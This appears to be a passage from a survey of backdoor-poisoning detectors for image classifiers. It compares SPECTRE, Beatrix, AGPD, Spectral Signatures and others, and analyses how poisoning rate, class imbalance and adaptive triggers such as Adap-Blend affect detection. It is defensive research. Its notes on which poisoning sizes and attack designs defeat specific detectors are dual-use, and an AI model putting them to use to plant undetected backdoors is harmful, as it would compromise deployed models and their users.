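Here Σ̃ is the covariance of the whitened class, ‖Σ̃‖ is its largest variance in any direction, *I* is the identity matrix, and Tr(*Q*) is the sum of *Q*'s diagonal entries. *Q* gives more weight to directions in which the whitened class varies more, and *α* sets how much more. When *α* is 0, all directions have equal weight and the score is the squared length of *h* divided by *k*. As *α* grows towards infinity, the score approaches the squared projection onto the direction of largest variance, which is the score Spectral Signatures uses. Hayase and colleagues set *α* to 4, which gives that direction about 55 times the weight of a direction with variance 1.

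Ranking by either extreme, the top direction alone or length, can fail. With a one-pixel trigger, the 500 poisoned samples varied in many directions after whitening, and the top direction was 36 degrees away from the line between the two means. Ranking by the top direction alone left 118 poisoned samples, ranking by length left 3, and an intermediate *α* of 4 left none. With 62 poisoned samples, each carrying one of three different pixels, only one direction was useful. Ranking by length left 22 of them, while the top direction and an *α* of 4 each left 5.

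SPECTRE was less reliable outside the main tests. Hayase and colleagues repeated the three-pixel attack with 125 poisoned samples on nine other pairs of source and target classes, and SPECTRE removed at most one poisoned sample for three of them. Yang and colleagues report that, with a blended trigger and 1% global poisoning, SPECTRE found 99.8% of poisoned samples on CIFAR-10 but 50.8% on Tiny ImageNet. This is probably because SPECTRE's estimator treats the majority as clean, but 1% of Tiny ImageNet is 1,000 images, twice the number of clean images in a class.

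### Beatrix: which features are active together

SCAn and SPECTRE both assume that representations are roughly Gaussian. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022) tested this assumption in *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* and found that about 60% of features were not normally distributed. They wanted to detect dynamic triggers, which differ from image to image and may hardly change the mean representation. Their detector, Beatrix, measures which feature maps are active in the same places.

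For every pair of feature maps in a layer, Beatrix multiplies the values at each position and adds up the products. These sums form a Gram matrix. Suppose two maps have four positions each, with a value of 1 at two of them and 0 at the others. Their entry in the Gram matrix is 2 if they are active at the same two positions and 0 if they have no active positions in common. Each map's average activation is 0.5 in both cases, so a detector that uses only averages can't distinguish the two cases. Beatrix also raises the activations to higher powers, usually up to the fourth, which gives strong activations more influence.

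It then compares each image with trusted images of the class that the network predicts. For each entry, it calculates the median over the trusted images and the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the typical distance from that median. Only values more than 10 MADs from the median add to the image's score, and they add more the farther out they are. To set the cut-off, the defender scores trusted images the same way and picks a percentile of their scores, such as the 95th.

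That choice implies a false positive rate of about 5%. Yang and colleagues measured 4.7% on CIFAR-10 and 5.5% on Tiny ImageNet under a blended trigger. Beatrix finds the target class by testing whether the flagged and unflagged images of each class come from the same distribution, without assuming that either group is Gaussian.

Ma and colleagues designed Beatrix to check images that users send to a deployed model. Against dynamic triggers, they report an F1 score of 91.1%, while the best earlier method reached 36.9%. Later papers also apply Beatrix to training sets, with very different results. Yuan and colleagues used one of the same dynamic attacks on CIFAR-10 with the same kind of network, and Beatrix found 0.4% of the poisoned samples. They gave it 10 trusted images per class, whereas Ma and colleagues used 30. Against SIG, a clean-label attack that adds a wave pattern, Yuan and colleagues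 report that Beatrix found none of the poisoned samples, while Yang and colleagues report 99.4%.

### AGPD: gradients instead of activations

Yuan and colleagues' method, AGPD, also compares samples with trusted images, but it uses gradients. For each training image, it calculates how much the network's output for the image's label would change if each activation changed slightly, then averages the results within each feature map to get a vector with one number per map. AGPD uses only the vector's direction. Yuan and colleagues reason that a backdoored network maps a patched truck and a real bird to similar activations although the images look nothing alike, so the gradients should point in different directions.

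AGPD first looks for suspicious classes. In each class, it finds the training image whose gradient makes the largest angle with the gradient of a trusted reference image. It then measures how widely the class's gradients are spread between these two directions, and marks the class as suspicious if its spread is far above the median for all classes. It does this for every layer and uses the layer where a class stands out most. In an all-to-all attack, every class is a target and none stands out, so AGPD uses a fixed limit for the spread instead.

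Within a suspicious class, each image gets a closeness score,

*s* = (1 − cos *θ*(far)) / ( (1 − cos *θ*(far)) + (1 − cos *θ*(ref)) ),

where *θ*(far) and *θ*(ref) are the angles between the image's gradient and the farthest and reference gradients. An image 10 degrees from the farthest gradient and 80 degrees from the reference gradient scores 0.02. AGPD removes all images that score below 0.05, finds the new farthest gradient, and repeats this until no images are left in the class. It then goes back to the round at which the distribution of scores had settled, and flags only the images it removed before that. The defender therefore does not need to assume a number of poisoned samples.

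In Yuan and colleagues' main CIFAR-10 tests, AGPD found 96.7% of poisoned samples on average and wrongly flagged 0.17% of clean ones. These tests used a global poisoning rate of 10%, or 5% for clean-label attacks. Yang and colleagues tested AGPD at a rate of 1% against Turner and colleagues' clean-label attack, and it found no poisoned samples and wrongly flagged 15.7% of clean ones. That is about 7,800 images, more than any CIFAR-10 class contains, so AGPD probably chose the wrong classes.

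### The eight detectors compared

All eight detectors need the training set and a network trained on it. They differ in what else the defender must supply and in the assumed difference between poisoned and clean samples.

| Detector | Output | Also needs | Assumption about poisoned samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation Clustering | two clusters per class, with a verdict | nothing (trusted images optional) | they form a separate cluster |
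| CCA-UD | any number of clusters per class, with a verdict on each | trusted images of every class | they are outliers, or share a feature that changes other images' predicted class |
| SCAn | a verdict on each class and two groups within it | trusted images | their mean differs but their covariance does not |
| FLARE | two clusters for the whole dataset | nothing | they form a denser group than the clean samples |
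| Spectral Signatures | a ranking within every class | assumed number of poisoned samples | they are far from the mean in the direction of greatest variance |
| SPECTRE | a ranking within one suspected class | assumed number of poisoned samples | they are a minority, and far from the mean after whitening |
| Beatrix | a score for each image and a verdict on each class | trusted images of every class | their feature maps are active together in unusual ways |
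| AGPD | suspicious classes and flagged images within them | at least one trusted image per class | their gradients point away from a trusted image's gradient |

The four scoring methods also differ in how many images they remove or flag when the data is clean. On clean CIFAR-10, a defender who assumed 500 poisoned samples would lose 7,500 images with Spectral Signatures and 750 with SPECTRE, which always selects one class as the target. Beatrix with a cut-off at the 95th percentile would flag about 2,500 images before its test for the target class. AGPD would flag none if no class looked suspicious.

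## Poisoning rate and class size

Most comparisons describe the size of an attack with a single percentage, the poisoning rate. Papers calculate it in at least three ways, so a rate of 10% can mean 500 poisoned samples in one paper and 5,000 in another. Even with a shared definition, the same rate makes poisoned samples a much larger share of a small class than of a large one, which affects every detector that works class by class.

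### Three meanings of "10% poisoned"

Tamang divides the number of poisoned samples by the size of the whole training set, which gives the global poisoning rate. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable Poisoned Sample Detection against Backdoor Attacks Enhanced by Sharpness Aware Minimization*, do the same. Guo and colleagues divide by all samples that bear the target label, which gives the within-class poisoned fraction. Hayase and colleagues divide by the clean samples of the target class only. On CIFAR-10, a dirty-label attack at "10%" therefore has three possible sizes:

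| Poisoned samples divided by | Used by | Poisoned samples | Global rate | Within-class fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all training samples | Tamang; Zhang and colleagues | 5,000 | 10% | 50% |
| all samples with the target label | Guo and colleagues | 556 | 1.1% | 10% |
| clean samples with the target label | Hayase and colleagues | 500 | 1% | 9.1% |

The last two definitions give nearly the same rate for small attacks but different rates for large ones. When a class contains as many poisoned samples as clean ones, the rate is 50% by Guo and colleagues' definition and 100% by Hayase and colleagues'. The 500 images that Hayase and colleagues call a 10% attack are a 1% attack by the definition of Zhang and colleagues, who consider attacks at that rate weak.

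### From global rate to within-class fraction

Let *p* be the global rate and *q* the target class's share of the dataset before the attack. A dirty-label attack moves a share *p* of the dataset into the target class, whose share grows to *q* + *p*. The within-class fraction is therefore

*c* = *p* / (*q* + *p*).

The formula also holds if the attacker adds altered copies and keeps the originals, as long as *p* is a share of the original dataset. For four of the datasets it gives:

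| Dataset | *q* | *p* = 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PneumoniaMNIST, smaller class | 25.8% | 0.4% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 16.2% | 27.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 1.0% | 4.8% | 9.1% | 33.3% | 50.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1% | 9.1% | 33.3% | 50.0% | 83.3% | 90.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.5% | 16.7% | 50.0% | 66.7% | 90.9% | 95.2% |

When 1% of the whole training set is poisoned, poisoned samples make up a small minority of the target class on CIFAR-10, half of it on CIFAR-100 and two thirds of it on Tiny ImageNet. If a detector does well on CIFAR-10 and badly on the other two, the higher share of poisoned samples in the target class may be the cause, rather than the images themselves.

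In a clean-label attack, no images change class, so *c* is *p*/*q*, and a 1% attack on CIFAR-10 poisons 10% of the target class. In an all-to-all attack on a balanced dataset, every class loses about as many images as it gains, so *c* equals *p* in each class. At a global rate of 5% on CIFAR-10, an all-to-all attack poisons 5% of every class, while a dirty-label attack with a single target leaves that class 33.3% poisoned.

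### One attack at three rates

Tamang's preprint of September 2026 is a useful test of these effects because it varies the poisoning rate and keeps the rest of the attack the same. It compares Spectral Signatures with a version of Activation Clustering on CIFAR-10 and PneumoniaMNIST, at global rates of 0, 1, 5 and 10%. The attack adds the white square from the earlier bird example and targets the first class of each dataset. Tamang trained a small custom residual network for ten epochs without data augmentation. The evidence comes from one author, one trigger and one architecture.

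The clustering uses principal component analysis where Chen and colleagues used ICA. For the spectral detector, Tamang converts each image's outlier score to a percentile rank within its class, then computes the AUROC over the whole training set. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned sample scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The averages over five seeds were:

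| Dataset | Global rate | Within-class fraction | ASR | Clustering TPR | Spectral AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PneumoniaMNIST | 1% | 3.7% | 98.9% | 0.996 | 0.986 |
| PneumoniaMNIST | 5% | 16.2% | 99.9% | 0.998 | 0.940 |
| PneumoniaMNIST | 10% | 27.9% | 100.0% | 0.995 | 0.894 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 9.1% | 91.7% | 0.916 | 0.934 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 33.3% | 96.5% | 0.960 | 0.811 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 50.0% | 97.2% | 0.000 | 0.545 |

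On CIFAR-10, both detectors failed at a global poisoning rate of 10%, the rate at which the backdoor worked best. The same rate did not cause this failure on PneumoniaMNIST, where the target class makes up a larger share of the dataset.

Tamang also combined the detectors by averaging each sample's percentile rank from the spectral detector with its clustering flag (1 or 0). On CIFAR-10, this combined score had an AUROC of 0.968 at 1% poisoning and 0.963 at 5%, but 0.545 at 10%. With every flag at 0, the combined score is half the percentile rank, so it orders the samples exactly as the spectral detector does.

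### The 35% size limit

Because 2-means also splits clean classes, Tamang flags the smaller cluster only if it contains at most 35% of its class. In the CIFAR-10 runs with a 5% poisoning rate, poisoned samples made up 33.3% of the target class, just under this limit. At 10% they made up half of it, so even a perfect split between poisoned and clean samples would leave both clusters too large to flag. Tamang checked the saved results and found that clustering flagged none of the 50,000 images in any of the five runs.

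If the clusters match the two groups, a limit *L* on cluster size corresponds to a global poisoning rate of *qL*/(1 − *L*). A 35% limit corresponds to 13.9% on PneumoniaMNIST, 5.4% on CIFAR-10, 0.54% on CIFAR-100 and 0.27% on Tiny ImageNet. An attacker who knows the limit can exceed it on CIFAR-100 with about 270 poisoned images.

Tamang did not confirm that the clusters matched the groups on CIFAR-10 at 10%. The absence of flags shows only that the smaller cluster in each class held more than 35% of that class. PneumoniaMNIST provides indirect evidence that they matched, since clustering at 10% flagged 466 to 471 of the 471 poisoned samples in each run and no clean ones. The k-means criterion is another reason to expect a good split. Separating two groups whose means are a distance Δ apart lowers the sum of squared distances by *c*(1 − *c*)Δ² per image. This reduction is largest when *c*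 is one half, and for the same Δ it is three times as large at 50% as at 9.1%. So 2-means may have separated the groups most easily at 10%, where the size limit prevented the poisoned cluster from being flagged.

Raising the limit to 50% would not help much. Because 2-means tends to halve clean classes, the detector would flag nearly half of each. Even at 35%, it raised substantial false alarms in two of the five unpoisoned CIFAR-10 runs. When half of the target class is poisoned, the smaller cluster could just as well be the clean one. CCA-UD avoids this last problem because it does not use cluster size.

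How well a fixed cut-off on a ranking performs also depends on the fraction of the class that is poisoned. Tamang tried a stricter rule that flags a sample only if clustering flags it and its spectral score is in the top 10% of its class. In one PneumoniaMNIST run at a 5% poisoning rate, this rule found 145 of the 235 poisoned samples (61.7%), while clustering alone found all of them. The target class had 1,449 members, so its top 10% could hold at most 145 poisoned samples, however good the ranking was.

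### How much of the spectral decline is real

The spectral AUROC fell with every increase in the poisoning rate on both datasets, but part of this decline comes from the percentile ranks. The ranks run from 0 to 1 in every class, even those without poison. If a third of the target class is poisoned and the ranking within it is perfect, the poisoned samples have ranks from 0.67 to 1. Some clean images from other classes also have ranks in that range and will outrank many of the poisoned ones, so the overall AUROC cannot reach 1.

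If *A* is the AUROC within the target class alone, the overall figure is

[ *qA* + (1 − *q* − *p*)( *c*/2 + (1 − *c*)*A* ) ] / (1 − *p*).

The first term compares poisoned samples with clean ones in the target class, and the second compares them with clean samples in all other classes. Setting *A* to 1 gives the highest possible AUROC. Solving for *A* with Tamang's figures gives the performance within the target class:

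| Dataset | Global rate | Reported AUROC | Highest possible | Within the target class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PneumoniaMNIST | 1% | 0.986 | 0.986 | 1.00 |
| PneumoniaMNIST | 5% | 0.940 | 0.941 | 1.00 |
| PneumoniaMNIST | 10% | 0.894 | 0.900 | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 0.934 | 0.959 | 0.97 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 0.811 | 0.851 | 0.94 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 0.545 | 0.778 | 0.58 |

On PneumoniaMNIST, the decline almost disappears because the spectral detector ranked images within the target class nearly perfectly at every poisoning rate. Tamang reports that the combined score beat the spectral score on this dataset, with an AUROC of at least 0.996 at each rate. The calculation suggests that the clustering flag helped mainly by identifying which class to search. On CIFAR-10, most of the drop between 1% and 5% poisoning also disappears, but the collapse at 10% does not.

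### A possible reason for the spectral collapse

Tamang does not explain this collapse. One possible explanation, derived here from the formula for the outlier score, is consistent with Tamang's results but not proven by them.

Suppose the direction of greatest variance, *v*, runs from the mean of the clean samples to the mean of the poisoned ones, and the two means are a distance Δ apart. The mean of the whole class lies between them, closer to the larger group. Its distance is *c*Δ from the clean mean and (1 − *c*)Δ from the poisoned mean. The outlier score is the squared distance from the class mean along *v*, so the average scores are

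poisoned: (1 − *c*)²Δ² + *s*²(*W*)

clean: *c*²Δ² + *s*²(*D*),

where *s*²(*W*) and *s*²(*D*) are the variances of the poisoned and clean samples along *v*. When poisoned samples are rare, the class mean stays near the clean samples and the poisoned ones score much higher. As *c* grows, the class mean moves towards the poisoned samples. At *c* = 1/2 it is equally far from both groups, and the distance between them no longer affects the ranking. Above one half, the clean samples score higher if Δ is large, so the detector removes them first.

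For a dirty-label attack, (1 − *c*)/*c* equals *q*/*p*, so if the variances are small compared with Δ², the average poisoned score is (*q*/*p*)² times the average clean score. On CIFAR-10, the ratio of the two averages is 100 at a global rate of 1%, 4 at 5% and 1 at 10%. On Tiny ImageNet, it is already 1/4 at 1%.

Suppose the one-dimensional class used earlier has ten clean images at 1 to 10 and ten poisoned samples at 31 to 40. The class mean is 20.5, so the clean image at 1 and the poisoned sample at 40 both score 380.25, those at 2 and 39 both score 342.25, and so on down to 10 and 31. The ranking is therefore no better than chance, although the gap between the groups is wide enough that 2-means would separate them perfectly.

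In Tamang's CIFAR-10 runs at a global poisoning rate of 10%, the calculated AUROC within the target class was 0.58, slightly better than chance. This could be because the poisoned samples varied a little more along *v* than the clean ones, or because *v* did not run exactly between the two means. If the explanation is right, ranking the samples by their signed position along *v* instead of its square should separate the groups again, and raising the global rate above 10% should push the AUROC within the target class below 0.5.

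Tran and colleagues' guarantee for Spectral Signatures covers only poisoned fractions below one half, so the failure does not contradict their theory. Their removal rule would not work at this rate either. If the limit on poisoned samples is correctly set to 5,000, the rule requires removing 7,500 images from every class, but each non-target class has only about 4,400 left after the attack.

### When the network barely learns the trigger

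At low poisoning rates, detectors have to find a small group of samples, and the network may learn the trigger only weakly. In Hayase and colleagues' one-pixel attack on CIFAR-10, 250 poisoned samples gave an ASR of 89%, 125 gave 63%, and the attack stopped working at around 64. Between about 64 and 256 samples, or 0.13% to 0.5% of the dataset, the backdoor can work while Spectral Signatures fails. A comparison that starts at a 1% poisoning rate leaves out this range.

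Zhang and colleagues argue that a weak backdoor itself causes poor detection. To measure a backdoor's strength, they add the trigger to clean images, record the average change in each neuron's activation, and take the mean of the two largest changes. Across several attacks and detectors on CIFAR-10, at poisoning rates of 0.5, 1 and 5%, this measure had a correlation of 0.71 with detection performance, which accounts for about half of the variation in performance. But a higher rate both strengthens the backdoor and enlarges the poisoned group within the class, so the correlation does not establish which of the two makes detection easier.

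The defender cannot raise the poisoning rate but can change how the network learns. Zhang and colleagues train it with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a method that researchers developed to help networks generalise. Ordinary training looks for weights *w* with a low loss *L*(*w*). SAM looks for weights whose whole neighbourhood has a low loss:

min over *w* of max over ‖*e*‖ ≤ *b* of *L*(*w* + *e*),

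where *b* is the size of the neighbourhood, 0.1 in these experiments. At each step, SAM first moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest. It computes the gradient there, then uses that gradient to update the original weights.

Zhang and colleagues found that SAM increased the activation changes of the neurons that responded most to the trigger and reduced those of some other neurons. SAM also made the clean samples of each class more varied, which can hide the poisoned ones. Zhang and colleagues therefore rescale the representations before passing them to a detector, much as SPECTRE does, but they estimate the covariance partly from trusted images. This gives every detector in the study, even Activation Clustering, access to 250 trusted images per class.

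Most of the benefit comes from SAM. With a blended trigger at a 5% poisoning rate, Spectral Signatures detected 32.9% of poisoned samples after ordinary training, 60.4% with rescaling alone, 90.6% with SAM alone and 94.6% with both. The false positive rate fell from 4.4% to 1.1%.

In their preprint, Zhang and colleagues report an average TPR gain of 34.38 percentage points, and the abstract of the 2026 ICLR version of *Reliable Poisoned Sample Detection* gives 34.3. The preprint's figure matches the average over five detectors on CIFAR-10 at a global poisoning rate of 5%, which is not a low rate. Beatrix gained 85.5 points, while the other four detectors gained 21.6 on average. Activation Clustering's gain came almost entirely from three of the ten attacks, where its TPR rose from under 3% to over 97%. Against the patch attack from *BadNets*, its TPR fell slightly, from 96.8% to 95.4%, and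 its false positive rate rose from 0.1% to 13.3%.

SAM also improved average detection at poisoning rates of 1% and 0.5%. At 0.1%, which is 50 images on CIFAR-10, the average TPR did not exceed 60% even with SAM. The average ASR at that rate was 31.8%, so a comparison that requires an ASR of at least 80% or 90% would exclude most of these attacks and would not show how a detector performs against a backdoor that works about a third of the time.

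### Unequal classes

The datasets behind most published results have classes of equal size, but many real datasets do not. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RPP*, tested what happens when the target class is much larger than the others. They kept one CIFAR-10 class at full size, cut the other nine, and relabelled poisoned images from the small classes as the large one. The imbalance ratio is the size of the largest class divided by that of the smallest. For a patch trigger and a blended trigger, the older detectors found these shares of the poisoned samples:

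| Imbalance ratio | Target's share of the clean data | Activation Clustering, patch | Spectral Signatures, patch | Activation Clustering, blended | Spectral Signatures, blended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 97.8% | 93.1% | 96.4% | 91.8% |
| 2 | 18.2% | 56.1% | 55.6% | 42.7% | 57.9% |
| 10 | 52.6% | 50.8% | 35.2% | 34.1% | 37.7% |
| 100 | 91.7% | 39.2% | 29.7% | 21.2% | 29.5% |
| 200 | 95.7% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 4.9% |

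Imbalance also changed which detector looked better. With the blended trigger, Activation Clustering found more poisoned samples on balanced data, but Spectral Signatures found more at every other ratio. At a ratio of 2, Spectral Signatures also had a lower false positive rate, 9.6% compared with 13.5% for Activation Clustering.

Lin and colleagues attribute the decline to the detectors' reliance on whole-class statistics, which the largest class dominates. For Activation Clustering, they point to how far clean samples outnumber poisoned ones. The conversion formula supports this, because a larger target class means a larger *q* and so a smaller within-class fraction at the same global rate. But this dilution probably doesn't explain the whole decline. At a global rate of 1%, a ratio of 2 would lower the fraction only from 9.1% to 5.2%, and on PneumoniaMNIST, Tamang's clustering found 99.6%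 of poisoned samples when they made up just 3.7% of the class. Reducing the size of nine classes also leaves the network fewer images to learn from, so the class ratio isn't the only thing that changes.

These causes are hard to separate because the table of detection results doesn't list the poisoning rate. Lin and colleagues used 0.3% in several related tests. At a ratio of 200, CIFAR-10 has 5,000 images in the large class and 25 in each of the others, so 0.3% of the total is about 16 images. Finding one of 16 would give a TPR of 6%, so an average TPR of 0.1% would require dozens of runs, and the actual attack probably used more than 16 poisoned images.

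The choice of target class matters as much as the imbalance itself. Those 16 images would make up 0.3% of the samples with the target label if the target were the large class, but 39% if it were a small one. Tamang's PneumoniaMNIST experiments target the smaller of two classes, and the other is 2.9 times its size. Lin and colleagues also tried small target classes, but only with their own detector.

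Imbalance also helps the attacker because a network trained on far more images of one class than of the others already tends to predict that class. On severely imbalanced MNIST, Lin and colleagues reached an ASR above 95% with 18 poisoned images, again 0.3% of the dataset. The backdoor can therefore work at within-class fractions that leave very few poisoned samples for clustering to group.

Their detector, RPP, avoids class statistics by testing each image separately. It adds random noise to the image three times and averages the largest change in any class's predicted probability:

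score = average of max over classes *k* of | *P*(*k*, *x*) − *P*(*k*, *x* + noise) |,

where *P*(*k*, *x*) is the probability that the network assigns to class *k*. A trigger tends to hold the prediction steady, so RPP flags images with low scores. It sets the cut-off at roughly the lowest 5% of scores among 100 trusted images.

Against the patch trigger, RPP detected 98.5% of poisoned samples on balanced CIFAR-10 and 83.3% at an imbalance ratio of 200. Its false positive rate rose from 5.9% to 14.3%, more than twice the upper limit of about 6% that the paper's theorem gives for these settings. The theorem assumes that trusted images and clean training images come from the same distribution, which was probably not true in the test. RPP therefore depends less on class size than the older detectors do, but imbalance still affects its cut-off.

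### Which rates to report

A comparison should give the number of poisoned samples, the number of clean samples with the target label, and the size of the dataset. Readers can then calculate any of the three rates. If an attack has several targets, or the dataset has unequal classes, they need both sample counts for each target class.

The rates should cover the points at which detectors are likely to fail. For a dirty-label attack on CIFAR-10, a reasonable set is 0, 125, 250, 500, 2,500, 5,000 and 10,000 poisoned samples. The two smallest attacks test whether a detector can find a backdoor that the network has only partly learned. In the middle two, poisoned samples make up 9% and 33% of the target class, fractions at which clustering and spectral ranking can both work. In the last two, they make up half of the class or more. Most attackers would not need 10,000 images on CIFAR-10, but on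 Tiny ImageNet a global rate of 1% produces the same within-class fraction.

Experimenters who compare datasets also have to choose which poisoning rate to keep constant. A within-class fraction of 5% requires 263 poisoned samples in a class of 5,000 clean images but only 26 in a class of 500, which may be too few to plant a backdoor. With a constant global rate, the network trains on the same share of poisoned images, but the poisoned fraction of the target class changes. Reporting the ASR at every rate lets readers tell whether a detector missed a working backdoor or the attack had barely worked.

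## Trigger types and the choice of attacks

Two attacks with the same number of poisoned samples can leave very different traces in a network's representations. Papers on new triggers often stress how hard the triggers are for people to see, but detectors that cluster or rank representations depend on other properties.

| Group | Attacks | Property it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | BadNets | every poisoned sample contains the same small, strong feature |
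| Blended pattern | Blended | the trigger is faint and covers the whole image |
| Transformation | WaNet (warping), BPP (fewer colour levels) | the trigger is a change to the image, not an added object |
| Frequency | FTrojan | the trigger is regular in the image's frequencies but hard to see in its pixels |
| Sample-specific | SSBA (also called ISSBA), Dynamic | the trigger differs from image to image |
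| Clean-label | SIG, LC, BAAT, COMBAT | poisoned and clean samples show the same kind of subject |
| Source-specific with cover samples | TaCT | the trigger works only on images from a chosen source class |
| Built to weaken latent separability | Adap-Blend, Adap-Patch | poisoned representations mix with clean ones |

The groups overlap. For example, BAAT's triggers are both clean-label and sample-specific, and WaNet is usually used with cover samples. Whether people can see a trigger is also a poor guide to how far poisoned samples separate from clean ones in a model's representations. *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) compared six established attacks and found that the simple Blended attack produced less separation than several attacks that researchers consider stealthier.

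### The argument for latent separability

The case for expecting poisoned samples to stand apart has three premises:

1. The network learns the trigger as a feature.
2. That feature differs from the features by which the network recognises clean members of the target class.
3. In the layer that the detector examines, this difference is large compared with the ordinary variation among clean images.

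A high ASR is good evidence that the network has learned the trigger. But ASR is measured only from the network's output, so it doesn't show in which layer the trigger has its effect.

Qi and colleagues explain why the trigger should differ from the class's own features by describing the backdoor as a shortcut. Recognising birds and recognising a white square are nearly unrelated tasks, so the network need not represent their examples alike. This reasoning is weaker for clean-label attacks, because a patched bird has bird features as well as the trigger.

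Tran and colleagues explained why the difference should be large. A patched truck still looks like a truck, so the trigger's signal has to be strong enough to outweigh the truck features. Only poisoned samples carry that signal, which separates them from the clean ones. This is the least secure of the premises, because it can be true in one layer and false in another, as the all-to-all attacks in *FLARE* showed, and because an attacker can choose training data that discourages the network from relying so heavily on the trigger.

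Even if all the premises hold, a detector can fail to find the poisoned group. For example, 2-means did not split the one-dimensional class with poisoned samples at 12 and 13 at the gap between the groups. A detector's failure is therefore not enough to refute latent separability.

### Attacks designed to remove the separation

Qi and colleagues raise the main objection with Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch, two attacks designed to violate the assumption of a large difference. Both attacks include cover samples, which keep the network from relying on the trigger alone but also weaken the backdoor. To compensate, the attacks use a weaker trigger in training than at test time. They also vary the trigger between training images, so that the poisoned samples are less likely to form a compact group.

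The main experiment used CIFAR-10 and ResNet-20, a small 20-layer network, with 150 poisoned samples per attack, or 0.3% of the dataset and about 3% of the target class. Adap-Blend also used 150 cover samples, and Adap-Patch used 300. The silhouette scores below are based on the true groups of poisoned and clean samples, not the clusters that a detector found. The last four columns give the percentage of poisoned samples that each detector caught, averaged over three runs.

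| Attack | ASR | Silhouette score | Activation Clustering | Spectral Signatures | SCAn | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.9% | 0.47 | 100.0 | 98.0 | 99.1 | 100.0 |
| Dynamic | 97.5% | 0.44 | 30.6 | 87.8 | 62.9 | 99.8 |
| LC | 93.6% | 0.40 | 33.3 | 94.4 | 66.7 | 100.0 |
| SSBA | 95.3% | 0.39 | 0.0 | 63.5 | 91.8 | 100.0 |
| TaCT | 96.5% | 0.29 | 33.1 | 62.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Blended | 89.0% | 0.26 | 0.0 | 53.8 | 0.0 | 96.4 |
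| Adap-Blend | 76.5% | 0.11 | 0.0 | 13.3 | 0.0 | 6.9 |
| Adap-Patch | 97.5% | 0.09 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

SPECTRE found at least 96% of the poisoned samples in every older attack and almost none in the two new ones, which also had by far the lowest silhouette scores. This is strong evidence that the new attacks weakened the separation between poisoned and clean samples.

Activation Clustering's scores of zero are harder to interpret. It found no Blended or SSBA samples, although SPECTRE's results show they were separable. When the number of Blended samples doubled to 300, it found 85.3% of them, so it probably missed the original 150 because the group was too small. Its three scores near one third also suggest that it found nearly all the samples in one run and none in the other two.

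Two control experiments suggest that the new attacks defeated the detectors because of their design, not their triggers or number of images. Without the adaptive measures, an attack using Adap-Patch's triggers reached an ASR of 100%, and SPECTRE found 94.7% of its samples. When the older attacks used 300 altered images, the same total as Adap-Blend, SPECTRE found at least 98.7%.

The new attacks did not remove the separation completely. When Qi and colleagues used the true labels to fit the best linear boundary between poisoned and clean samples, the two distributions still differed. The attacks were also clearly easier to detect with 1,000 poisoned samples than with 150. Detection also depended on the network. On VGG-16, a larger network, Spectral Signatures found 59.3% of Adap-Blend samples and 53.3% of Adap-Patch samples. On GTSRB, SPECTRE missed every Adap-Blend sample, but it also missed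 every sample of the ordinary Blended attack, so its failure there can't be attributed to the adaptive design.

### Replies to the objection

FLARE tries to address this by looking for separation in all layers at once. *FLARE* reports that the detector found 92.1% of Adap-Patch samples on CIFAR-10 and wrongly flagged 1.05% of clean ones. But the test used a poisoning rate of 10%, or 5,000 samples, which is five times the number at which the attack had already become easier to detect. The result therefore doesn't show that FLARE can find Adap-Patch samples when there are only a few hundred.

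*Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) argues that defenders should actively separate poisoned samples from clean ones rather than wait for the separation to arise by itself. Its method, Confusion Training (CT), trains a network on the suspect data together with trusted images that carry random labels. The random labels get a high weight and disrupt what the network would normally learn about classes such as birds or trucks, but they leave the link between the trigger and the target class intact. The network then fits most poisoned samples and fails on most clean ones, so the images it still classifies according to their labels are suspicious.

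CT's performance against Adap-Blend varied by dataset. When Yang and colleagues tested it, CT detected none of the poisoned samples on CIFAR-10, but 98.6% on CIFAR-100 and 85.0% on Tiny ImageNet.

Other researchers keep the idea of separability but measure it differently. *Stronger Separability, Stronger Defense* (Cheung, Xie and colleagues, 2025) accepts that recent attacks can break separation in representations and bases its detector on influence, the effect that a training sample has on the trained model. *BARBIE* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) criticises both clustering and distances as measures of separability, although its method classifies whole models rather than samples.

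*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj et al., 2023) shows that without assumptions about the structure of the training data, backdoors cannot be distinguished from naturally occurring features. For example, if some bird photographs contain a branch, a network may learn to associate the branch with birds, much as it would learn a trigger. Every detector therefore needs some assumption about how triggers differ from such features. The paper assumes that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. An attack with a weak trigger could violate that assumption, just as Adap-Blend violates the assumption of latent separability.

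### The Hidden Trigger test

*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash, 2020) tests an attack in which the trigger never appears in the training data. The poisoned samples are correctly labelled images of the target class with small changes that make their representations resemble those of triggered images from another class.

The detection test used ten pairs of ImageNet classes. For each pair, Saha and colleagues retrained only the last layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier already trained on ImageNet, to distinguish the two classes. The target class had 800 clean training images and 100 poisoned ones. With the backdoor, average accuracy on triggered images from the source class was 43.7%, compared with 98.7% for a clean model, so the attack succeeded on about 56% of these images.

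Spectral Signatures was then run on the class known to be poisoned in each pair, and flagged 135 of its 900 images. It found none of the 100 poisoned images in eight of the ten pairs, 8 in another and 55 in the last. Saha and colleagues attribute this to a lack of separation between poisoned and clean images. But if the two groups had simply been mixed together, flagging 135 images would have caught about 15 poisoned ones in each pair. The eight zeros mean that the poisoned images had systematically low outlier scores, perhaps because they lay close to the class mean in the direction of greatest variance.

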